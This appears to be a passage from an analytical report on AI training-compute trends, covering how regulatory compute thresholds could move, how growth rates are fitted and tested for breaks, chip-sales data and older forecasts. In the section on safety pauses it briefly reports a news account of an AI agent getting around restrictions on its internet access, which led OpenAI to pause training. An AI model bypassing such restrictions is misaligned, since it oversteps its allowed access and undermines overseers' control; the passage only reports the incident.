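This rule requires no new data, and developers can plan around it years ahead. But the threshold would not cover any known model, because the largest run in Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a run of 1.25×10^27 FLOP would occupy about 407,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly a quarter of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Laboratories are reluctant to commit so many chips to one model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a run that would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.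 Josh You of Epoch AI called that "pretty irresponsible", since the company also needs chips for customers and experiments.

A small error in the growth rate also compounds. Over three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises to 6.4×10^26 at 4× a year and 2.2×10^27 at 6×, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate. Even the lower figure exceeds Grok 4's training compute. The largest known training run grew about 3.9× a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, but the record then stood for at least fourteen months. A fixed schedule would keep raising the threshold during such a pause.

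A threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest known run would respond:

5×10^26 / 10 = 5×10^25 FLOP

That is 25 times lower than the scheduled figure, and it depends on a single estimate. Two posts on the LessWrong forum suggest the estimate is out of date. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, based on a calculation that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak would do 1.3×10^27 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure, probably for Mythos 5. If that figure is right, the threshold should be 1.3×10^26. But the calculation only shows what a company could have done with its chips, and using the 16-bit peak would halve the answer. A regulator would want the developer's own figure before moving a legal threshold by a factor of 2.6.

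A frontier-relative threshold is attractive mainly because it keeps the number of models to supervise steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how much compute developers will use for training, divides it among runs of different sizes according to past patterns, and counts the runs above each threshold. It expects 103–306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and a median of 81 above 10^26. The number of new models crossing each of these fixed thresholds is forecast to rise every year, while the median forecast for models within one order of magnitude of the largest run stays at 14–16 a year.

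Epoch AI's forecast, which covers only notable models, is similar. It projects about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and 11 models released in 2030 within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The 2030 count falls to 3 if only one or two developers can keep paying for the largest runs, and rises to 56 if investment booms and spreads widely. The rule therefore keeps the count steady only if the gap between the leader and its rivals stays about the same.

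Ranking models by training compute and covering the top 10 or 20 would fix the number of models covered. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends this aim. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position. Its four authors include Lennart Heim and Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla, so it isn't independent of the other work on this subject.

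Epoch AI's mid-2025 list *Models over 1e25 FLOP* shows how a ranking would have worked. It gives compute estimates for 25 of its 33 models. Covering the top 10 of those 25 would have meant a threshold of about 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and covering the top 20 a threshold of about 1.2×10^25. But the order is very uncertain. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in eleventh place, ranges from 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the model could rank anywhere from third to about twentieth. A developer could reasonably object to legal duties that depended on such a ranking.

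A top-N rule also has to count training runs instead of products. Otherwise, a company could push four competitors off the list by releasing five versions of one model. N depends on how many models a regulator has the staff to evaluate, rather than on how many are dangerous.

### Rules that follow money

A cost threshold covers any model whose training costs more than a set amount, which the regulator updates for inflation. Erben and colleagues consider this feasible but see little advantage in it. There is no agreement on whether training costs should include staff and experiments. The regulator would also have to adjust for changes in the price of computing as well as for better algorithms.

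The effect of a dollar limit depends on the price index used to adjust it. If the regulator adjusts the limit by the price of computing, it pays for the same number of FLOP every year, so it works like a fixed compute threshold but takes more administration. Adjusting by consumer prices, as California's SB 1047 would have done, lets the number of FLOP change. In early 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $21 million at $3.05 an hour, the middle of the range for one-year H100 contracts. If the limit were set at that amount and consumer prices rose 3% a year, it would reach about $24 million by October 2026, enough for 1.2×10^25 FLOP at $2.74 an hour.

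The limit barely changes in FLOP because H100 rental prices were not much lower in late 2026 than in early 2023. If price-performance had improved 1.35× a year, the long-run rate Erben and colleagues cite, the same $24 million would have bought about 3×10^25 FLOP. In both cases the limit falls well behind the leaders, whose training costs have grown about 3.5× a year.

Revenue is easier to check than training cost, because companies already have to account for it, but a revenue test can miss a small company with a very capable model. Total compute spending follows AI development more closely. It includes experiments, reinforcement learning and failed runs, so a company can't reduce it by making its final training run smaller. A fixed dollar amount would still go out of date quickly, given the 3–4× annual growth Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

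A law could set its threshold relative to the largest developer, for example by covering every company with at least a tenth of the leader's computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the threshold would be 174,000. All five developers that Epoch AI tracks would be above it, the smallest with about 620,000. At $2.03 per H100e-hour, the rate that OpenAI's spending implies, MiniMax could rent only about 8,000 H100e for a year with its $141 million research budget. The law would not cover a company of that size even if it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

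Such a law would also have to specify whose compute counts. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It isn't obvious whether the law should count only the capacity that each developer procures and controls. If it did, a company near the limit could stay below it by having a cloud partner serve more of its customers.

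### Review by experts

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to change a threshold: an automatic link to the largest runs, reviews at fixed intervals, and ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body. They worry that an automatic link would miss gains in algorithmic efficiency. Fixed reviews leave time for consultation, but developers can time their projects around them, and much can change between reviews. A permanent body can respond faster and build up expertise, but it costs more to run and can surprise developers.

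One paper tentatively recommends ongoing assessment, but its executive summary suggests reviews twice a year, with the option of calling an extra one. The two proposals are compatible if permanent staff follow the evidence and publish changes on a regular timetable. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and whether training has become more efficient.

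The best threshold depends partly on the time between reviews. Erben and colleagues assume that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or about twofold in six months. Suppose a regulator that reviews its threshold every six months wants to cover 15 models, which would take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP today and 2×10^26 in six months. Setting it at 10^26 would cover too many models by the next review, while setting it at 2×10^26 would cover too few at the start. A threshold of 1.4×10^26 would stay within a factor of 1.4 of the ideal throughout. With yearly reviews, even the best compromise could be off by a factor of two or more.

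The study recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP for now. On the mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above that level, though eight of the largest models had no estimate. The new threshold would therefore probably have covered fewer models than the study's target of 10 to 20. But if the number of models above it rose from 10 to 30 during 2026, as Epoch AI projected, it would pass 20 in less than eight months.

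Forecasts are not precise enough to replace regular counting. For three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the study's predictions of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP run from 25 to 2,007. A regulator couldn't use an 80-fold range to decide how many evaluators to hire. Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 spans only a factor of three, but it depends on developers continuing to divide their compute among models much as they have.

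Reviewers also need to watch for signs that training compute is no longer a good guide to capabilities. For example, developers might keep improving old models with further training that uses little compute. Capabilities could then rise a lot while FLOP totals hardly changed, and adjusting the threshold would not solve the problem. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. They were more concerned that algorithmic efficiency could start to improve faster than training compute grows, which would put pressure on regulators to lower the threshold.

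### Where each rule puts the threshold

The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and shows where each rule would have put the threshold by late 2026, except where it gives another date.

| Rule | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the number alone | None | 10^25 FLOP |
| Raise it 5× a year | One growth rate, chosen at the start | 1.25×10^27 FLOP |
| One order of magnitude below the largest run | A reliable figure for one run | 5×10^25 FLOP, or 1.3×10^26 on the forum estimates |
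| Top 10 or top 20 models | Comparable figures for dozens of runs | 3.6×10^25 or 1.2×10^25 FLOP (mid-2025) |
| Cost, adjusted for consumer prices | Rental prices and a definition of cost | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| A tenth of the leading developer's capacity | Chip use by company | 174,000 H100e (end of 2025) |
| Same capability as in 2023 | The rate of algorithmic progress, here 3× a year | 3.7×10^23 FLOP |
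| Expert review | Developers' reports and permanent staff | 10^26 FLOP, if reviewers follow Erben and colleagues |

The highest FLOP figure is about 3,400 times the lowest. Nearly all of that difference arises because the rules have different purposes: one is meant to keep up with the leaders, and the other to keep covering what a 2023 model could do. Better data on training runs would not make the two figures agree.

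A threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest training run is probably the best starting point for selecting the most advanced models. It needs less information than a ranking, and it stops rising when the largest run stops growing. One order of magnitude is only a convention, though Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about that size because new techniques can make a model more capable after training. They also think regulators should be able to override any automatic rule as they learn which models are risky.

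### Objections to a moving threshold

Developers keep many of the necessary figures secret. On the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI marked 10 of the 33 models as speculative, and it couldn't rule out 22 others. Estimates made from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a rule ties the threshold to the largest run, though, a hidden run makes the threshold too low. The rule then imposes duties on some developers who should have been exempt, but it doesn't miss any model it should cover.

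A regulator can also get better figures than outsiders can. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and provide it on request. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for it in two forms. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. The other uses the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

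Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed calculation. The two methods usually agree within a factor of two, so a tenfold gap would suggest false reporting. The checks are weaker against a company that invents a consistent set of numbers or never reports a run. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it harder for EU officials to get records from cloud companies.

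Strategic disclosure is a more serious problem, because it can push the threshold up. If a laboratory announced a run of 2×10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, and a rival's model at 10^26 would fall below it. The laboratory's largest model would still be covered, so it would gain only if it wanted to exempt its own smaller models. Regulators could make exaggeration less useful by counting only verified runs and using the geometric mean of the five largest. If the leader tripled its claimed compute, the mean would rise by only about 25% (3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25).

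Uncertainty about future thresholds is a smaller problem for developers when the threshold rises, because at worst a company has prepared for duties it no longer has. A falling threshold could impose new duties during a training run, which usually takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the expected range of future thresholds so that companies can plan. A law could go further and apply the threshold in force when the developer commits its chips to the run.

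The strongest objection is that a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a larger one. If the largest run grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, a developer could match today's leading model with a run below the moving threshold after

log(10) / log(5 × 3) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities will spread in this way, but they would lower the threshold only as a last resort because it would bring in many older models. They would rely on other rules, including the Commission's power to designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. That works only if officials find the model, and they are less likely to find it if its developer has no duty to notify them.

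Keeping two thresholds would reduce this problem. Developers with models above a fixed threshold could be required to notify the regulator and document those models, which takes little work, while expensive evaluations could be required only above a moving threshold. If the fixed threshold were 10^25 FLOP and efficiency improved 3× a year, a developer matching Grok 4 three years after its release would need about 1.9×10^25 FLOP and would still have to notify the regulator. A year later it would need only about 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the fixed threshold, so that threshold would eventually have to come down too.

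## Fitting trends, removing them and testing for breaks

The reliability of a threshold that rises 5× a year depends on how accurately that rate was measured. Analysts get rates like this by fitting a line to a few dozen uncertain estimates, and their choice of which estimates to use can change the rate considerably. That choice also affects whether a series seems to speed up or slow down.

### The log-linear fit

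A quantity that grows by the same factor every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Analysts therefore fit

log10(value) = a + b × time + error

The slope b is growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and the yearly growth factor is 10^b. Cottier and colleagues fitted this line to the amortised training cost of 41 models and got a slope of 0.38, with a 90% interval of 0.29 to 0.47. At that slope, cost grows 2.4× a year (2.0× to 2.9×) and doubles about every nine months.

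The interval is narrow when the points lie close to the line and when their dates are spread out. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the last 27 months of that period, the rate was 4.4×, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. The two central rates are almost the same, but the interval for the shorter period is wide enough to include a halving or doubling of the long-run growth rate.

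A fitted interval covers only the scatter around the line, so it doesn't allow for a poor choice of sample. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs they had to estimate, the sample shrank to 22 models and the growth rate rose from 2.4× to about 3× a year, just outside the original interval. Projected from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, the cost at the start of 2027 would be $1.1 billion at 2.4× a year and $2.6 billion at 3×.

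Errors that affect every model equally distort a growth rate less. When Cottier and colleagues varied their assumption about how fast hardware loses value, the average cost estimate fell by 15% or rose by 10%, but the growth rate didn't change significantly. Moving the assumed dates of hardware purchases and training runs had a similarly small effect.

### Which models go into the sample

Cottier and colleagues included a model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They compared this with other rules, such as taking models above a certain percentile or a certain distance from the long-run trend. Most of the rules gave similar results, and so did using the top three, five or twenty instead of the top ten. But selecting by distance from the trend left out many early models and made cost growth look slower.

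They preferred a ranking because it depends only on whether the database contains the largest models, while a percentile also depends on how many small models it contains. If a database doubles in size by adding small models, its top 10% includes twice as many models, and the extra ones are smaller than those already there. A ranking has a weakness at the start of a series, though, because the first ten models in any database are automatically in its top ten.

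Epoch AI now uses the top five language models for its main training-compute trend. The table compares that trend with results from other samples. The last two rows use the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4, which differ by a factor of about 24.

| Sample | Period | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× |
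| Top five language models at release | Since 2020 | 5× |
| Running record | GPT-4 (March 2023) to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 3.9× |
| Running record, including the wait since Grok 4 | March 2023 to September 2026 | 2.5× |

The difference between growth of 4.1× and 5× a year compounds to a factor of 2.7 over five years. A sample of all notable models reflects AI research in general, and its compute will grow more slowly than compute at the frontier if researchers also publish many small models.

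The running record, the largest run known at each date, gives the least reliable trend of these series. It has few points and can't fall, and a line fitted only to the record-setting models ignores the time since the last record. Including that time lowers the growth rate from 3.9× to 2.5×. Neither figure is wrong, but the lower one treats the lack of a larger known run as evidence that nobody has trained one, which is doubtful when developers disclose so little.

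Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found a doubling every nine months for the leading systems, with 1.6× a year from more chips and 1.6× from faster ones. The comparison is weak evidence that construction has sped up, because the two estimates differ in what they track as well as in period. The faster rate is from a later period and follows a single record-holder instead of a group.

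### Removing a trend

Subtracting a fitted trend from the data, called detrending, makes departures from the trend easier to see. In the invented example below, a laboratory rents all its computing and switches to a new chip in Year 4, when rental prices also stop falling.

| Year | Spending, $ million | Rent per chip-hour | H100e per chip | Rent per H100e-hour | Compute bought, million H100e-hours |
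|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $4.00 | 1.0 | $4.00 | 50 |
| 2 | 310 | $3.00 | 1.0 | $3.00 | 103 |
| 3 | 440 | $2.25 | 1.0 | $2.25 | 196 |
| 4 | 900 | $5.50 | 2.5 | $2.20 | 409 |
| 5 | 2,200 | $7.00 | 2.5 | $2.80 | 786 |

Spending accelerates sharply, from growth of 1.4× in Year 3 to 2.0× in Year 4 and 2.4× in Year 5.

The analyst first converts to constant units. The new chip does the work of 2.5 old ones, so its rent of $5.50 equals $2.20 per H100e-hour. Without this step, the laboratory would seem to have cut its computing by 16% in Year 4, from 196 million chip-hours to 164 million.

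The next step is to deflate spending by dividing it by the rent per H100e-hour. The last column of the table shows the resulting compute, which roughly doubles every year.

The analyst then takes logarithms and subtracts the expected path, which here is a line fitted to Years 1 to 3 and extended to Year 5. The line rises 1.48× a year for spending and 1.98× a year for compute.

| Year | Log spending | Expected | Left over | Log compute | Expected | Left over |
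|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.31 | −0.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.48 | +0.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 2.65 | −0.01 | 2.29 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.82 | +0.13 | 2.61 | 2.59 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 3.34 | 2.99 | +0.35 | 2.90 | 2.89 | +0.01 |

By Year 5, spending is 2.2 times (10^0.35) its expected level, while compute is about 1% above its expected level. The amount of compute the laboratory bought grew at the old rate, and the extra money went on higher prices.

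The answer depends on which years the analyst uses to fit the expected path. If the analyst uses all five, the last two pull the path upwards, and spending in Year 5 appears only 22% above trend. It is better to fit the path to an earlier period, chosen before looking at the later data.

Whether compute accelerated also depends on the price paid. If the laboratory had signed a long lease in Year 4 and still paid $2.20 per H100e-hour in Year 5, its $2.2 billion would have bought 1,000 million H100e-hours, 29% above the expected path. An analyst who used the market rent of $2.80 would miss this acceleration.

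### Testing for a break

A break is a lasting change in a series' level or growth rate. One way to look for it is a piecewise fit, which lets the line bend at a chosen date:

log10(value) = a + b × time + c × (time since the break)

The last term is zero before the break, so c measures the change in slope. If c is close to zero compared with its standard error, the data don't show a change in growth.

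When a series might also jump, the analyst can fit separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst needs to know whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, compares the sums of squared errors:

F = [(S1 − S2) / 2] / [S2 / (n − 4)]

S1 is the sum for one line, S2 is the total for two lines, and n is the number of observations. A large F is evidence of a break.

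The usual significance level applies only if the analyst chose the break date for a reason outside the data, such as a product launch. Someone who tries 20 dates and reports the one with the strongest result will often find a break in a series that has none. If the 20 tests were independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The real chance is lower because the tests share data, but searching for a break date still requires a stricter threshold than testing a single date.

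Rolling windows are a simpler check. The analyst calculates growth over four quarters, then moves the window forward one quarter at a time. This shows roughly when growth changed, although a sudden break will look gradual because it takes a year to pass through the window.

None of these tests shows that one series caused another to change. Two series that both rise over time will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Suppose that over eight years, training compute rises 0.7 OOM a year and a capability score rises 14 points a year. Their deviations from these trends are random and unrelated, typically 0.2 OOM for compute and 5 points for the score. A regression of the score on compute would still explain about 96% of the score's variation. A better check is to compare the detrended series, or their yearly changes, to see whether unusually large increases in compute came with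 unusually large gains in capability.

The same problem makes it hard to measure algorithmic efficiency. New frontier models usually use both more compute and better methods, so a regression can't easily separate their contributions. This probably helps explain why Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly efficiency gain ranges from 1× to 50×.

### The slowdown in compute sales

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Data that Epoch AI published for its price-performance series make it possible to test this slowdown. Multiplying each chip line's performance per dollar by the money spent on it gives the total performance sold, set here to 100 for the first quarter of 2023.

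| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 191 | 298 | 401 |
| 2024 | 611 | 758 | 968 | 1,432 |
| 2025 | 1,942 | 2,432 | 3,334 | 4,033 |
| Growth over four quarters, 2024 | 6.1× | 4.0× | 3.2× | 3.6× |
| Growth over four quarters, 2025 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 3.4× | 2.8× |

A trend line can fit the data closely and give a narrow interval for the growth rate even when it misses a break. A single line through all twelve quarters gives growth of 3.6× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.3× to 3.9×, and explains 98.5% of the variation. But separate lines give 6.3× for 2023 and 3.1× for 2024–2025, both outside that interval.

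The Chow test for a break at the start of 2024 gives F ≈ 14, well above the 4.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. Moving the break one quarter earlier raises F to about 24. It also raises the estimated growth before the break from 6.3× to 8.9× a year, because that estimate then uses only three quarters.

There is strong evidence that growth slowed, but not that it slowed on a particular date. Sales grew 91% in the second quarter of 2023, 56% in the third and 35% in the fourth, which looks more like a gradual slowdown than a sudden one. A gradual slowdown is expected after the launch of a successful chip, since sales that start near zero can't keep growing so fast. The test also assumes that errors in one quarter are unrelated to errors in the next. This is doubtful here, because Epoch AI has to convert some companies' fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, which can spread one error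 across two periods.

A change in coverage also makes the supposed break harder to interpret. Epoch AI's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips start in the same quarter, the first of 2024. In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data, those three companies account for about 25% of that quarter's computing power. Total sales rise 73% from the previous quarter, but sales by Nvidia and Google, which the data cover in both quarters, rise only 30%.

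This jump makes growth in 2024 look faster, so it can't have created the slowdown. With only Nvidia and Google counted, sales grew 5.9× in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023 and 2.6× in the year to the third quarter of 2024.

The 3.1× growth in 2024–2025 is higher than Epoch AI's 2.5× partly because the units differ. The price-performance data use TPP, which counts the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Measuring the GB300 at 8 bits instead lowers the rate to about 2.7×. Epoch AI's figure also includes sales from 2026.

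Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Even a sizeable slowdown would take time to show. If growth fell from 2.5× to 2× a year, sales would be about 5% lower than expected after one quarter and 15% lower after three. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Nvidia's H100 shipments in a single quarter extends about 15% either side of the central estimate, so three quarters of slower growth could be hard to distinguish from errors in the data.

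### Faster growth in the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) seems to show a break in the other direction. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Analysts fit the index without taking logarithms because it rises roughly in a straight line.

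The date has an outside justification, which makes this more convincing than a break found by searching. But the comparison is between two kinds of model, not one series before and after September 2024. Once reasoning models were ahead, laboratories had less reason to put their best methods and largest budgets into other models, so non-reasoning models may have improved more slowly than they would have if reasoning models had never appeared. The gap of 8 points a year is probably better read as the difference between the two groups than as the effect of reasoning.

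A stronger test would fit the whole frontier, including models from before September 2024, with and without a change in slope at that date. It would then repeat both fits with different sets of benchmarks, since the distances between scores depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, tested how soon this kind of index could reveal an acceleration, particularly one that might come from AI systems automating AI research. Their method combines about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale. It scores models without using information about time or compute, so the scores don't assume any particular trend. In simulations, they reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

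That is fast compared with the evidence from chip sales, but real data would probably take longer. If the rate of progress doubled from 14 points a year, the gain over three months would be only 3.5 points larger. Old ECI scores can move by a few points when Epoch AI refits the scale, and a laboratory may release a much better model in one month and nothing in the next. In the simulations, progress also sped up on a single date. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be more gradual and would need a different test.

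Some of the delay also comes before any public score exists. A laboratory might use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and then even a good test based on public benchmarks would start late.

### Revisions that look like changes

Publishers improve their methods and add new data, so a growth rate can change even when nothing has happened in the industry. Epoch AI's published figures for the growth of computing capacity include all of these:

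| Growth per year | What is growing | Chips covered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Total stock | Nvidia only | Since 2019 |
| 3.3× | Quarterly sales | All major designers | Since 2022 |
| 2.5× | Quarterly sales | All major designers | Since 2024 |
| 2.6× | Total stock, in 8-bit operations | All major designers | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| 4.6× | Total stock, in agentic capacity | All major designers | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

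The headline growth figure fell from 3.3× in early 2026 to 2.5× in November mainly because the two fits cover different periods. Epoch AI got 3.3× (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) by fitting a single line to quarterly sales since 2022, including the surge in 2023. The newer fit leaves out that surge. Growth did slow, but around the end of 2023, nearly three years before the headline figure changed.

The 3.3× figure is also confusing because it is described as growth in "total available computing capacity", although the fit uses quarterly sales. Stock and sales grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a long time. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 while newly installed computing power grew 2.7×. Epoch AI's 2.3× figure does describe a stock, but only of Nvidia chips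 and over a longer period.

The revision to chip price-performance is harder to trace. Epoch AI's dashboard used to give growth of 37% a year and now gives 49%. The notes to the new series explain how it works but don't mention the old figure, so the reason for the change is uncertain.

New data could account for most of it. The current method gives 49% when the series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025, but 39% when it ends in the second quarter and 29% when it ends in the first. Each added quarter includes more of the switch to Blackwell chips, which pulls up the end of the line. An analyst using the same method in the summer of 2025 would have published a figure close to 37%.

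A change of unit is just as plausible. Cottier and colleagues used a rate of 0.14 OOM a year, or 38%, from an Epoch AI study of 32-bit performance, and noted that counting shorter number formats would raise the rate. The new series uses TPP, which counts them. The effect can be large. Between the P100 in 2016 and the GB300 in 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year in TPP, 42% at 16 bits and only 5% at 32 bits.

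Applying the new method to the old data settles such questions. Any difference from the old figure comes from the method, and any further difference after adding the new data comes from the data. This works only if someone has kept the old data, so anyone who relies on a published series should save each version with its date.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the results behind the capability index also change periodically as new data arrive. Epoch AI announced its switch to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, and the dashboard's next update came a day later. Comparing the current rate of 14 points a year with a rate from an older version could mix a change in progress with a change in method.

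Incomplete data can also look like a break. In the January 2026 version of the sales data, sales of Nvidia's B300 were 1.37 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.45 million in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure covers sales only up to 26 October, when Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended. Epoch AI marks it as incomplete, but a chart or automatic test that ignores the label would show sales falling by two thirds.

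### What to check before calling a break economic

A break that survives these checks may come from a change in demand or in investors' confidence, or from another event that bends the series in a similar way. These causes usually affect the other indicators differently, and the table shows the probable first effects of each.

| Cause | Spending | Chip rents | Chips delivered | Largest training run |
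|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand for AI | Slows | Fall | Slow later, as orders end | Slows |
| Shortage of chips or power | Holds up or rises | Rise | Slow | May slow |
| Gap between chip generations | Little change | Little change | Slow, then recover | Little change |
| Safety pause at one developer | Little change | Little change | No change | Delayed |
| Less disclosure by developers | No change | No change | No change | Seems to slow |

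For most of 2026, a shortage of computing power is the main alternative to weaker demand as an explanation for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that Anthropic began limiting access at busy times in March, and that OpenAI shut its video tool Sora the same month to free computing power. In April, GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its coding assistant. If the number of users or tokens had grown more slowly that spring, weak demand would have been a poor explanation. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, so a later dip in construction could also have political causes.

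An economic explanation should also predict whether spending will rise or fall. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a company that chooses the size of its language model and the amount of training data to maximise profit. When each dollar buys more FLOP, the company spends more on training if computing is the main limit, but less if data are the limit, because the same training run has become cheaper. Higher chip prices could therefore reduce training spending in the first case and increase it in the second. The model assumes that the company has no competitors, which is a poor description of the AI industry, but it shows why prices alone can't explain a bend in spending.

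In 2026, safety decisions became another possible cause of a break in the trend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI announced no end date for the second pause, but by mid-November Epoch AI had published tests of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

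A short pause would barely show in a chart of training compute. At 5× growth a year, a run that finishes two weeks late is about 6% below trend, far less than the threefold error in many of the estimates. A three-month delay would put the run a third below trend, which could matter in a series with only a few points. Neither pause explains why the record for the largest known run had stood since July 2025, because it was already more than a year old when the first pause began.

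A pause in training needn't reduce spending, because a developer that rents chips usually has to pay for them whether or not it is training. It may also use them to serve customers or do other research. Spending on compute would then stay on trend while the largest training run fell below its trend. The same pattern can appear when a developer decides to spend more on experiments. Company announcements are the best way to distinguish a pause from a shift toward experiments, so it helps to mark the dates of pauses on the chart.

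The end of a pause can also look like faster progress. If a laboratory delays a model by two months and then releases it shortly before the next one, the capability index will show a flat period followed by an unusually steep rise. A test that starts in the flat period would show an acceleration, even if the laboratory's research had continued at a steady pace.

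## Forecasts that take compute as an input

A growth rate fitted to past training runs becomes a forecast when someone extends it into the future. Most such forecasts combine projections of how much developers will spend, how many FLOP each dollar will buy, and how efficiently training methods will use those FLOP. Several well-known forecasts are now old enough to check, but a small overall error can result from large errors in these projections that partly cancelled out.

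### The 2018 trend and the argument from cost

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. OpenAI did not project prices or spending. It argued that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018 as long as the trend continued.

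The comparison with Moore's Law, which made this growth look so striking, also changed. An early version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, assumed that chip performance doubles every 18 months, which would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period. OpenAI later assumed a doubling every two years, which gives a 7-fold increase. Although the data on AI were the same, AI compute had therefore outgrown Moore's Law by a factor of 25,000 in the first version and 43,000 in the second.

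The trend broke almost immediately. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 5× a year since 2020.

Cost is the obvious reason such a trend couldn't last, as Carey (2018) argued within two months in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out the costs in detail for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 8.64×10^19 FLOP, and priced one at $450 on Google's TPU v3 running at full speed. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 of these, or $1.65 million.

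They also estimate that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. At the same TPU price, AlexNet would have cost about $3 to train. Developers could easily increase spending several hundred thousand times from $3, but the same increase from GPT-3's cost would require hundreds of billions of dollars.

Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling and held the price of computing constant. The largest run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. The second date would move to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Cheaper computing makes little difference because each halving of the price delays the date by only about 3.4 months.

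Their price path turned out to be too pessimistic. An H100 rented at the advertised October 2026 rate of $3.53 an hour gives about five times as much peak computation per dollar as their TPU, and about eleven times as much at the one-year contract rate of October 2025. Even the larger gain would have delayed the crossing by only a year, so the main conclusion holds despite a large error in price.

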